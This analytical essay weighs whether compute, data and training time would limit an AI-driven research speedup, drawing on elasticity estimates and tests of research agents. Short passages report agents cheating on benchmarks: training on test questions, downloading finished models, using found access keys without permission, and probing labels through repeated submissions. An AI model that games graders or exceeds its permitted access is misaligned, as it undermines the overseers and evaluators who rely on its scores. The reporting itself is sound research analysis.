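The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly research compute per employee (K/L) responds to the wage relative to the price of compute (w/p). Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory increases its compute per employee by about 41%, and compute's share of spending falls. If σ is 1, compute per employee doubles and the share stays the same. If σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples and the share rises. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought so much more of it that the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

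In the second version, the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the amount the experiment needs. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew faster, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. If laboratories could easily replace these experiments with labour, they should have shifted their spending towards staff. They didn't, which suggests that the two are complements. The equation gains a term for training compute, T:

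ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

Better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they raise the value of research compute and training compute in the same proportion. A laboratory could avoid the limit for a while by keeping capability constant and using better algorithms only to reduce the compute needed for training. T would then shrink, and the laboratory could run more experiments. It could also use the freed compute to run more AI researchers, though they would be no smarter than before.

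Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in labour cost | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
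| With adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. They are probably too small, because the method used to calculate most of them requires many companies and there are only four. Whitfill and Wu also calculated larger standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data, 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second. With these larger errors, the near-frontier estimate is compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7, the value for manufacturing.

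Whitfill and Wu describe the last row as qualitatively similar to the rest, but in the first column it moves σ from well above 1 to 0.89, and a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. The adjustment treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, with efficiency doubling every eight months. It seems to leave out that better algorithms also give the laboratory more useful compute per employee. Judging from the two published estimates, correcting both price and quantity would give a σ of roughly 1.5. Such a correction moves σ towards 1 but can't move it past 1, so the 0.89 is poor evidence that raw compute and labour are complements.

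### What the compute proxy does to the result

The least reliable figure in the panel is research compute, which laboratories rarely disclose. Whitfill and Wu estimated training compute from the models each company had released and assumed that research compute was always one third of that, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year, which would make research compute nine times training compute.

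The constant in the equation would absorb an error that stayed the same every year, but a changing ratio would distort the estimate of σ. If laboratories gradually shifted compute from final runs to experiments, research compute per employee rose faster than the panel shows, and the baseline σ is too low. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the problem could be worse for the second version, because a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so they are estimating how laboratories adjusted an input that doesn't vary in their data.

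The assumption also undermines a test that seems to favour the second version. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute model were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls from 2.58 to −0.10. Because research compute in this panel is training compute divided by three, adding training compute to the right side puts the same data on both sides. This can lower the estimate of σ even if the raw-compute model is correct. It also helps explain why the second version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

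Neither estimate is very reliable, and the near-frontier one is less reliable than its small standard error suggests. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The larger disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to get bigger as models do. That can't be settled with panel data constructed by assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute.

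### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker forecast how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, compute drives both training and algorithmic progress.

By their estimates, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer if algorithms are held constant. If experiment compute also grows tenfold, and r for that input is 0.95, better algorithms lengthen the horizon by another factor of about 2.7, making it almost eight times longer in total. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

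The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, as the press reported them in September 2025. Growth in compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth in compute has slowed.

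The result depends on the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did test another part of the model, using language models of different sizes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers used their compute. This supports the link between training compute and task length, but has no bearing on whether researchers could find better algorithms without more chips.

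The rise also seemed to level off in the largest models. If it really did, the delays would be longer, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The calculation mistakenly gives labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute, but correcting this only changes the 45% to about 47%. A more serious limitation is that it counts only OpenAI's staff as labour, and their number grows about 1.6-fold a year. It leaves out AI labour, which could grow far faster on existing chips. If AI researchers could make up for some of the missing compute, the delay would be shorter than the calculation suggests.

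Recent progress fits the model poorly. The model relies on a steady seven-month doubling of the time horizon from 2019 to 2025, whereas Chan, Winter and colleagues report a doubling about every three months since 2024. If the time horizon grew in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute would also have had to more than double, but the spending figures show no such jump. Reasoning models are a likely cause of this speedup. Their arrival shows that software progress can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, although one new method may bring only a temporary gain.

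### Which way the other errors push

Compute and labour grew together throughout the period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An estimate of r that counts only researchers is therefore too high for a laboratory with a fixed set of chips, and even more so if part of the gain depended on growing scale. Leaving out improvements made after pre-training lowers the estimate.

The same problem affects σ. Compute became cheaper relative to wages in most years, so the price ratio follows a nearly steady trend, and the effect of anything else that changed steadily can look like a response to prices. After the scaling laws of 2020, laboratories had a new reason to buy chips, and investors gave them more money for it. They might have bought far more compute per employee even if prices had stayed the same. This would make the baseline σ too high and exaggerate how easily labour can replace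 compute.

The estimates from spending also assume that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If laboratories can't get enough chips, they spend less on compute than they want to, and compute looks less important than it is. If they can't hire enough good researchers, compute looks more important than it is. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's draft guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its chips would raise it by 18%, even though the company spends more on chips. If that's right, compute's weight in research effort is about 0.29 instead of two thirds. The estimates of r would then be divided by 1.4 instead of 3, and the central estimate of r for language models would stay above 1.

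Davidson's point about smarter researchers also applies to Whitfill and Wu. They treat every employee as equally capable, so in this respect their panel estimates probably understate how well AI labour could replace compute.

Finally, compute at laboratories grew faster than staff over the decade, whereas in an intelligence explosion labour would grow faster than compute. The equation assumes that σ is the same at every ratio of compute to labour. If σ falls as labour becomes abundant, software progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, and estimates from the past would be too optimistic. If laboratories learn to work with less compute once labour is cheap, the estimates would be too pessimistic.

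### Experiments to replace the statistics

Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of the same records would add little, and that researchers should run experiments. They proposed randomly assigning researchers to groups with different compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. If the groups with little compute found nearly as many improvements as the others, compute would be less of a bottleneck than the near-frontier model implies. A second experiment would test how well algorithms that work in small training runs perform in larger ones. A third would measure the gains from better data and better algorithms separately.

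Randomly assigning compute to research teams would solve the main problem with the historical record, which is that well-funded teams also tend to have the best people and the most recent ideas. But academics can't afford experiments near the frontier. They could measure how well an idea carries over from a tiny model to a small one, but they would still have to extrapolate to the larger sizes in dispute. Only the leading laboratories could run experiments at those sizes.

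Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomise both the labour and the compute their teams receive. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and offer two cheaper options. A laboratory could use AI labour in place of human labour in the experiment, or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

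The survey would be easy to run, but it would tell us little about σ. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. No manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The answers would be more useful for showing whether compute or labour is scarcer today, and how much teams lose to crowding when both inputs double.

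Larger increases in labour would distinguish the possibilities, because their predictions differ widely at 100 times the labour. No laboratory can give a team 100 times as many people, but it can provide 100 times as many AI agents while holding the team's budget for experiments constant. The trial would also have to count the compute used to run the agents.

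## Experiments in which AI agents do machine-learning research

No laboratory has published a trial with a hundredfold increase in AI labour, but researchers have run many smaller tests in which an AI agent uses some chips to try to improve a score without human help. These tests give an idea of what agents run short of first.

### One turn of the loop

The simplest example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that edits a training script, trains a small model for about five minutes on one GPU (the usual kind of AI chip), and checks the validation loss (the model's error on text kept out of training). The agent keeps the edit if the loss went down; otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else. A person writes only the instructions. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's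 instructions covered what to do, what not to change and when to stop.

In an early run by Karpathy, the agent carried out about 700 experiments in two days on a training program he had already tuned at length, Data Science Dojo reports. About 20 of them (3%) led to real improvements. Some critics quoted by Fortune say this is little more than AutoML, an automated search that Google and Microsoft have used for years. One difference is that a language model can write code that nobody listed as an option in advance.

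Each turn of the loop requires tokens, chip time and waiting. The tokens can be cheap. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used such a loop, typically for 50 to 200 turns per run, to design models that are easy to interpret. Its final experiments generated about 70 million tokens in total, and repeating the ones that used Claude would cost three months of a $100 subscription.

Waiting matters more when training runs are longer. Five-minute runs give an agent up to 12 results an hour. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), a system built for runs that can last hours or days, completed just over 500 cycles in a month across four projects, or about four a day for each project. It uses no tokens while it waits, because an ordinary program checks whether training has finished. The agents in *Athanor* (2026) launch a job and carry on with other work, which makes better use of the agents but doesn't make the result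 arrive any sooner.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a longer run, which shows where the time and money went. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on one H100 to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that had only been pre-trained, better at writing short Python functions. The agent found a dataset, wrote a training program and a filter to keep out the test problems, and started training on 203,000 examples. At the chip's speed, training would have taken almost 15 hours. The training run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, and the agent got nothing from it.

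The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, it trained once more, on up to 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%, up from zero at the start. The tokens cost $4.62. The chip cost $23 to $28, at $2.50 to $3 an hour, which is five to six times as much as the tokens.

Compute was the main expense, but the agent used about 60% of its chip time on a run that could never have finished. It could have discovered this with a simple calculation in the first few minutes. Better judgement would have more than doubled its useful compute.

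### Better agents on the same chips

The full PostTrainBench repeats this exercise for 28 combinations of four small models and seven tests, with ten hours on one H100 for each. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The versions that the models' developers had trained for release scored 51.1%.

Much of the agents' early progress may have consisted of teaching the models how to format an answer, since the untrained models score 18.1% when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Later agents have gone well past that level. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the same protocol, up from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025. The chips and hours were the same throughout, so the whole improvement came from better agents.

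It isn't clear what accounts for the remaining gap. Developers use thousands of GPU hours to prepare a model for release and want it to do well on many tasks, whereas the agent has ten hours and trains the model for a single test. This narrower goal sometimes lets the agent do better than the developer. An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, against 67% for Google's own version. Giving the agents a hundred hours instead of ten would help show how much of the gap is due to compute, but Rank and colleagues tested only one time budget.

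Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues had to use another language model to check every run for rule-breaking.

### A contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun has a longer human record to compare with. It is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. AI agents share credit with a person for four of those records. The agents' changes were real but fairly shallow improvements, such as faster memory access or a better learning-rate schedule. Many recent human improvements are no deeper, so these four cases are weak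 evidence about whether agents have worse ideas. The record also leaves out failed attempts and the compute they used.

Compute doesn't seem to have limited the human contestants much. Two people with 25 records between them each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and mostly tested on a single GPU. One of them thought ideas were the bottleneck.

In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect had two agents spend two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). Using the company's idle chips, the agents carried out about 10,000 runs. These took a lot of compute, about 14,000 hours on H200s, which are somewhat better chips than H100s. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

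Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes a larger experiment with 153 runs and 18 models. Each agent had eight H200s and no internet access. It started from a method that needs 3,290 steps and was told only that a better one existed. By then the claimed human record was 2,600 steps.

| Model | Steps after one day | Best result, in steps | Days taken | Gap to human record closed |
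|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Running the agents for longer helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. Fable 5 had saved 280 steps after one day and 564 after almost nine, which is twice the gain for nearly nine times the running time. GPT-5.6 Sol also roughly doubled its gain when it ran six times as long. Using the better model helped more than running longer, since Fable 5 saved more steps in one day than GPT-5.6 Sol did in six on the same number of chips.

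Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs and continued only the most promising. The results are therefore too noisy to rank models that finished close together, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is several times larger than the typical difference between runs.

Fable 5 also beat the two agents from May by about 200 steps, using an eighth of their combined chip time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Fable 5 is newer and its training data may have included more recent methods. Still, the result is what one would expect if good judgement can replace a lot of experiment compute.

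The public logs support this reading. Almost every model found similar ideas, but strong agents differed from weak ones in how they tested them. Weak agents gave up on an idea after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea didn't work. Strong agents repeated borderline experiments, retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and dropped components that had stopped helping. In 42 runs, the agent worked out that starting two recipes from the same random seed makes a small difference between them visible without extra training.

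Even the best agents produced no fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the published literature. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is due to a limit of the models or to the contest, in which small adjustments reliably improve results.

Agents do much worse on problems that people have already worked on extensively. Prime Intellect cites NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had 2.7 days on eight H100s and recovered less than a tenth of five months of human progress. METR gave six agents up to $10,000 and five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026. Careful re-testing showed that the two best had made training only 1 to 1.5% faster, equal to one or two typical human records. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Human labour would have cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so the agents were competitive with people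 for the first few thousand dollars of spending at most. Prime Intellect's agents, by contrast, started from a method that lacked many known improvements.

None of these tests estimates σ, because a longer run gives an agent both more time to think and more experiments.

### Measuring judgement in GPU hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring what judgement is worth in compute. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, but can't write any experiment code. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Differences in score should therefore reflect "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, rather than programming ability.

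There are eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing pre-training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding agent. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

The measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model needs 20 GPU hours to reach a score that takes the expert 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. In comparable tests from 2024, agents beat experts on short budgets but fell behind on longer ones, whereas the best agent is now ahead at 40 GPU hours.

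The compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. A simpler measure, the final score relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The trends probably differ because an expert's score rises slowly towards the end of a run, so a slightly better result can correspond to a large saving in GPU hours. Both measures are legitimate, but the compute multiplier is the one that matters for a laboratory short of chips.

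It also bears on m, the number of times useful experiments per chip double for each doubling of software quality. In the earlier example, m had to exceed about 0.44. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months and better judgement doubles the value of a GPU hour every three months, m is 1.5. If the value of a GPU hour doubles only every 14 months, as it did at the older rate, m is 0.32.

This is a crude calculation, because some of the newer models' judgement also comes from larger training runs. TasteVal can't test the near-frontier objection, since every experiment has to fit on one H100 however good the models become. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, which they acknowledge may make the models look better than they are. They also put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model, where it raised the probability of a runaway driven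 by research taste alone from 51% to 88%. They rightly call this substitution naive, since the faster trend is less than a year old.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence from real research, using 129 moments from early 2026 when an Anthropic researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

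These cases were selected because the researcher's next step had been a poor one. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models can catch some of researchers' mistakes, but these results aren't evidence that the models choose better than researchers overall.

AI agents are further ahead when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic points out that the multiples depend on how slow the starting code is, so the results don't imply that a real training run would go 52 times faster.

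### When the score becomes the weak point

The most ambitious case is an open problem in AI safety. If people one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, they will have to train those systems with flawed feedback. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method closes, from 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

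In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in compute and model use. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people could work at most 336 hours in a week. But the agents cost about $22 an hour, including compute, which is less than a researcher's wage.

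Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas. But when all nine started without guidance, they soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. They did much better when each began with a different, loosely described direction. These results fit Trammell's worry that copies of one model share blind spots. A short list of directions was enough to fix the problem here, but nobody knows whether that would work for nine thousand agents.

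The agents did worse when they had to follow fixed workflows. When left to organise themselves, they tended to test a doubtful assumption with a quick experiment that used little compute before starting full training, much as an experienced researcher would. This habit would be useful in a laboratory with scarce chips.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On the coding questions, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find the correct label. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very tight. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and they used the chat data for the main experiment partly because it was harder to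 cheat on.

The team concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Such evaluations require human thought, at least for now, and may also require compute, because the obvious way to catch a trick that works on only one dataset is to test it on several others and on larger models.

### Predicting results instead of running experiments

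Most research agents still decide which ideas to keep by running all of them, according to *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). A model that could predict which ideas would work would save much of the compute this takes.

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked language models to predict which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and could look up related papers, chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

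The comparison with human experts is weaker because it uses only 45 pairs, all about language models. The system got 29 right (64.4%), and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic after the fact would have given 27. A better test used 35 unpublished ideas, some generated by AI, and the system was right 63.6% of the time.

That accuracy would be useful, but it wouldn't transform what a laboratory could do with its compute. Suppose a laboratory can test only one idea from each pair. If it picks at random, it tests the better one half the time. With a predictor that is right 63.6% of the time, it tests the better one 27% more often, as though it had 27% more chips. At 77% accuracy, the equivalent is 54% more. The predictor itself needn't use much compute. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*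 (2026) found that small models trained for the task match or beat frontier models, though it didn't test how much they would help a working research system.

Another way to save compute is to stop bad experiments early. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could forecast the rest of a real training run from its first 20%, its settings and its code. A score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program without access to the settings or code. On the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.43 and the program scored 0.13.

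Knowing what a change was supposed to do helped most when the early training curve didn't indicate the outcome. In one set of runs, where a code change took effect only after the part shown to the models, the two strongest models correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs from a description of the change. Picking whichever run was ahead was right for 46% of the pairs. In a pilot study on pre-training runs, using forecasts to choose which run to continue gave nearly the best final result with at least a third less compute than continuing the early leaders. But no method could reliably identify the runs that would fail, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to stop.

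These savings multiply together, so a laboratory that picks better ideas and also stops weak runs early might get twice as much from its chips. But progress on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating only if the savings kept growing as the models improved. The best predictors were trained on records of past experiments, and only a few companies have such records for frontier-scale runs.

### Whether small results hold at full size

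Some discoveries from small runs carry over to larger models. The Muon optimizer, which a person invented early in the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The changes that Karpathy's agent found also worked on a model twice as deep, according to VibeCodeHQ, a secondary source. That model was still tiny compared with frontier models.

The methods that the safety agents discovered had mixed success in new settings. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the methods from the chat data on maths and coding problems. The best one worked on both, and the other worked only on maths. They then tried one of the stronger methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger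 model's knowledge well enough, but one attempt isn't enough to be sure. In August 2026, a method that agents had found for reducing deceptive behaviour still worked on a model 4.5 times larger than the one they had developed it on.

The clearest gain at frontier scale came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it made a piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by about 1%. Engineers can test this kind of improvement at small scale by timing the new code on a few chips and checking that it gives the same answers, and the speedup will carry over to a run that lasts months. A change to the training data or the optimizer can't be tested this way, because its effect on learning can depend on the size of the model.

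Automated systems can also produce papers that researchers find convincing. The AI Scientist, a system described in *Nature* in March 2026, proposes ideas, runs the experiments and writes them up. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshop reviewers don't check whether a finding would improve a frontier model.

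There is fairly strong evidence that agents can use scarce compute well on problems where a result takes minutes or hours and a numerical score measures improvement. On those problems, agents ran short of judgement and new ideas while there was still useful work to do with their chips. The same may not be true at a frontier laboratory. If the shortest informative test of an idea took a month on a large cluster, that cluster would produce 12 results a year, as many as Karpathy's loop can produce in an hour.

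## Data and training time as limits

Faster coding doesn't give a laboratory more text to train on. AI agents can write better programs for collecting web pages, but they can only collect pages that already exist. More chips can generate more text, but a model that trains on its own unchecked output may learn little from it and can even get worse. Training also takes time, no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory has.

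### The supply of human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast when developers would have used all public human text. In the June 2024 version, they estimated that the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged only 10–40% of web text good enough to train on, but training on the same text several times can help as much as having up to five times more text. These adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

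The largest training sets at the time held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date would be about a year earlier if developers kept training smaller models on extra text, which makes them cheaper to run.

The need for text seems to have grown more slowly than this, at least at Anthropic. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which Villalobos and colleagues use, a training run of C operations needs about √(20C/6) tokens. A run of 10^26 operations, the ceiling Kaplan gave for most of the Claude models released in 2026, would need 18 trillion tokens, less than 5% of the stock. The 2024 trend would have reached nearly 60 trillion by now. Chan and colleagues warn that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current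 pace of progress after 2028, but they cite the same forecast, so their warning isn't independent evidence.

The date also matters less for a software-driven explosion. If the stock of chips is fixed, C hardly grows, and by this rule neither does the amount of text a model needs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so it doesn't depend on a growing supply.

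Forethought considers data quality a bigger problem. Developers now improve it by drawing on human skill, such as by paying experts for worked solutions or having AI rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

People couldn't write enough new text to delay a shortage of training data by much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and social media posts might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy.

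Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. The evidence on training with such text was mixed. Repeated training on model output can make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data worked much better in mathematics, programming and games, where answers can be checked independently.

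### Learning from tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning relies on such checks. Suppose the task is to fix a software bug. The model receives the code and some tools, and makes 64 separate attempts. A grader, usually another program, runs the software's tests on each attempt, and four attempts pass. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in those four attempts more likely, and the process repeats with other tasks. Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug, because its own successful attempts serve as the new data.

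In reinforcement learning, a model learns only if some of its attempts do better than others. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and their suppliers for Epoch AI in 2026, report that developers look for tasks that a model can solve at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, 128 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is 12%, and the model needs 1,000 attempts on average for each success. Reinforcement learning therefore replaces some human data with compute, and the compute needed rises steeply as tasks get harder.

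One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A lab whose models improve faster will therefore use up its tasks faster and need harder ones to replace them.

A training task costs roughly $200 to $2,000 to build, though a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The simulated environment in which the model works can cost extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute, which is more than most tasks cost to build.

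Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, and training on them would cost about $1.2 billion in compute. OpenAI's projected R&D compute bill for 2026 was about $19 billion, so money is unlikely to limit the supply of tasks.

Quality is harder to buy. A badly designed task lets the model earn a high score without solving the problem. On coding tasks, for example, models have looked up the fix in a later version of the same software. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Some contractors, for instance, might secretly use language models to do it.

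### Whether AI can build the tasks

If AI could build good tasks, a large AI workforce would supply much of its own training data. Cost is not an obstacle, since *ClawEnvKit* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each, while a person needs hours to build one. One agent interprets a written request, another builds the environment, and a third checks it. If a check fails, the system tries up to three more times before discarding the task.

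*AutoGym* (2026) argues that environments, rather than learning algorithms, increasingly limit the progress of AI agents. A language model that writes a task in a single pass struggles to make the difficulty right and the grader reliable. A task that costs 8 cents is still expensive if it wastes $2,400 of compute. *EnvHarness* (2026) notes that developers have to generate far more environments than they need and filter them heavily, and still can't be sure the remaining ones are correct.

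*EnvHarness* avoids part of this problem by modifying existing environments instead of creating new ones. Agents that learned in the modified environments scored up to 9 points higher on new tasks than agents that learned in the originals. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model diagnose its own weaknesses and adjust its training environment to them. Its adjustments worked better than carefully designed human schedules and adjustments made by much larger GPT and Gemini models. A laboratory might therefore need little extra inference compute to decide what its models should train on next.

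These methods work best where someone has already built a sound environment or a reliable check. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, concludes that agents need large-scale, diverse and reliable experience, and that building individual environments isn't enough to provide it. Better models should write better graders, but they will also be better at fooling graders, and nobody knows which ability will improve faster.

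### Quick and slow feedback

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in moments, and it can run tests on code. Chan and colleagues observe that AI research has a similar advantage, because agents can quickly try a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress.

Experiments in biology, by contrast, are slow, costly and only partly informative, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), so an AI system would have to learn from sparse and noisy results over days or months. In a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 researchers in the US and UK reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but a large minority had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), a leader of the study said that tasks AI may not yet do very well still constrain discovery.

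Business tasks give both fast and slow feedback. A program can immediately check whether an agent filled in an expense report correctly, which is partly why laboratories are buying so many office tasks. But it can take a year to find out whether a new pricing plan drove customers away, and the company can't repeat that year 64 times.

Models that improved only on checkable tasks could still speed up AI research a lot, because much of that research is scored on measures such as code speed, model error, and the number of problems solved. AI agents are strongest on these tasks, as the previous section described. How large the speedup could be depends on what share of the research remains unscored, because in Tadepalli's model the tasks that AI can't do limit the gain from the others.

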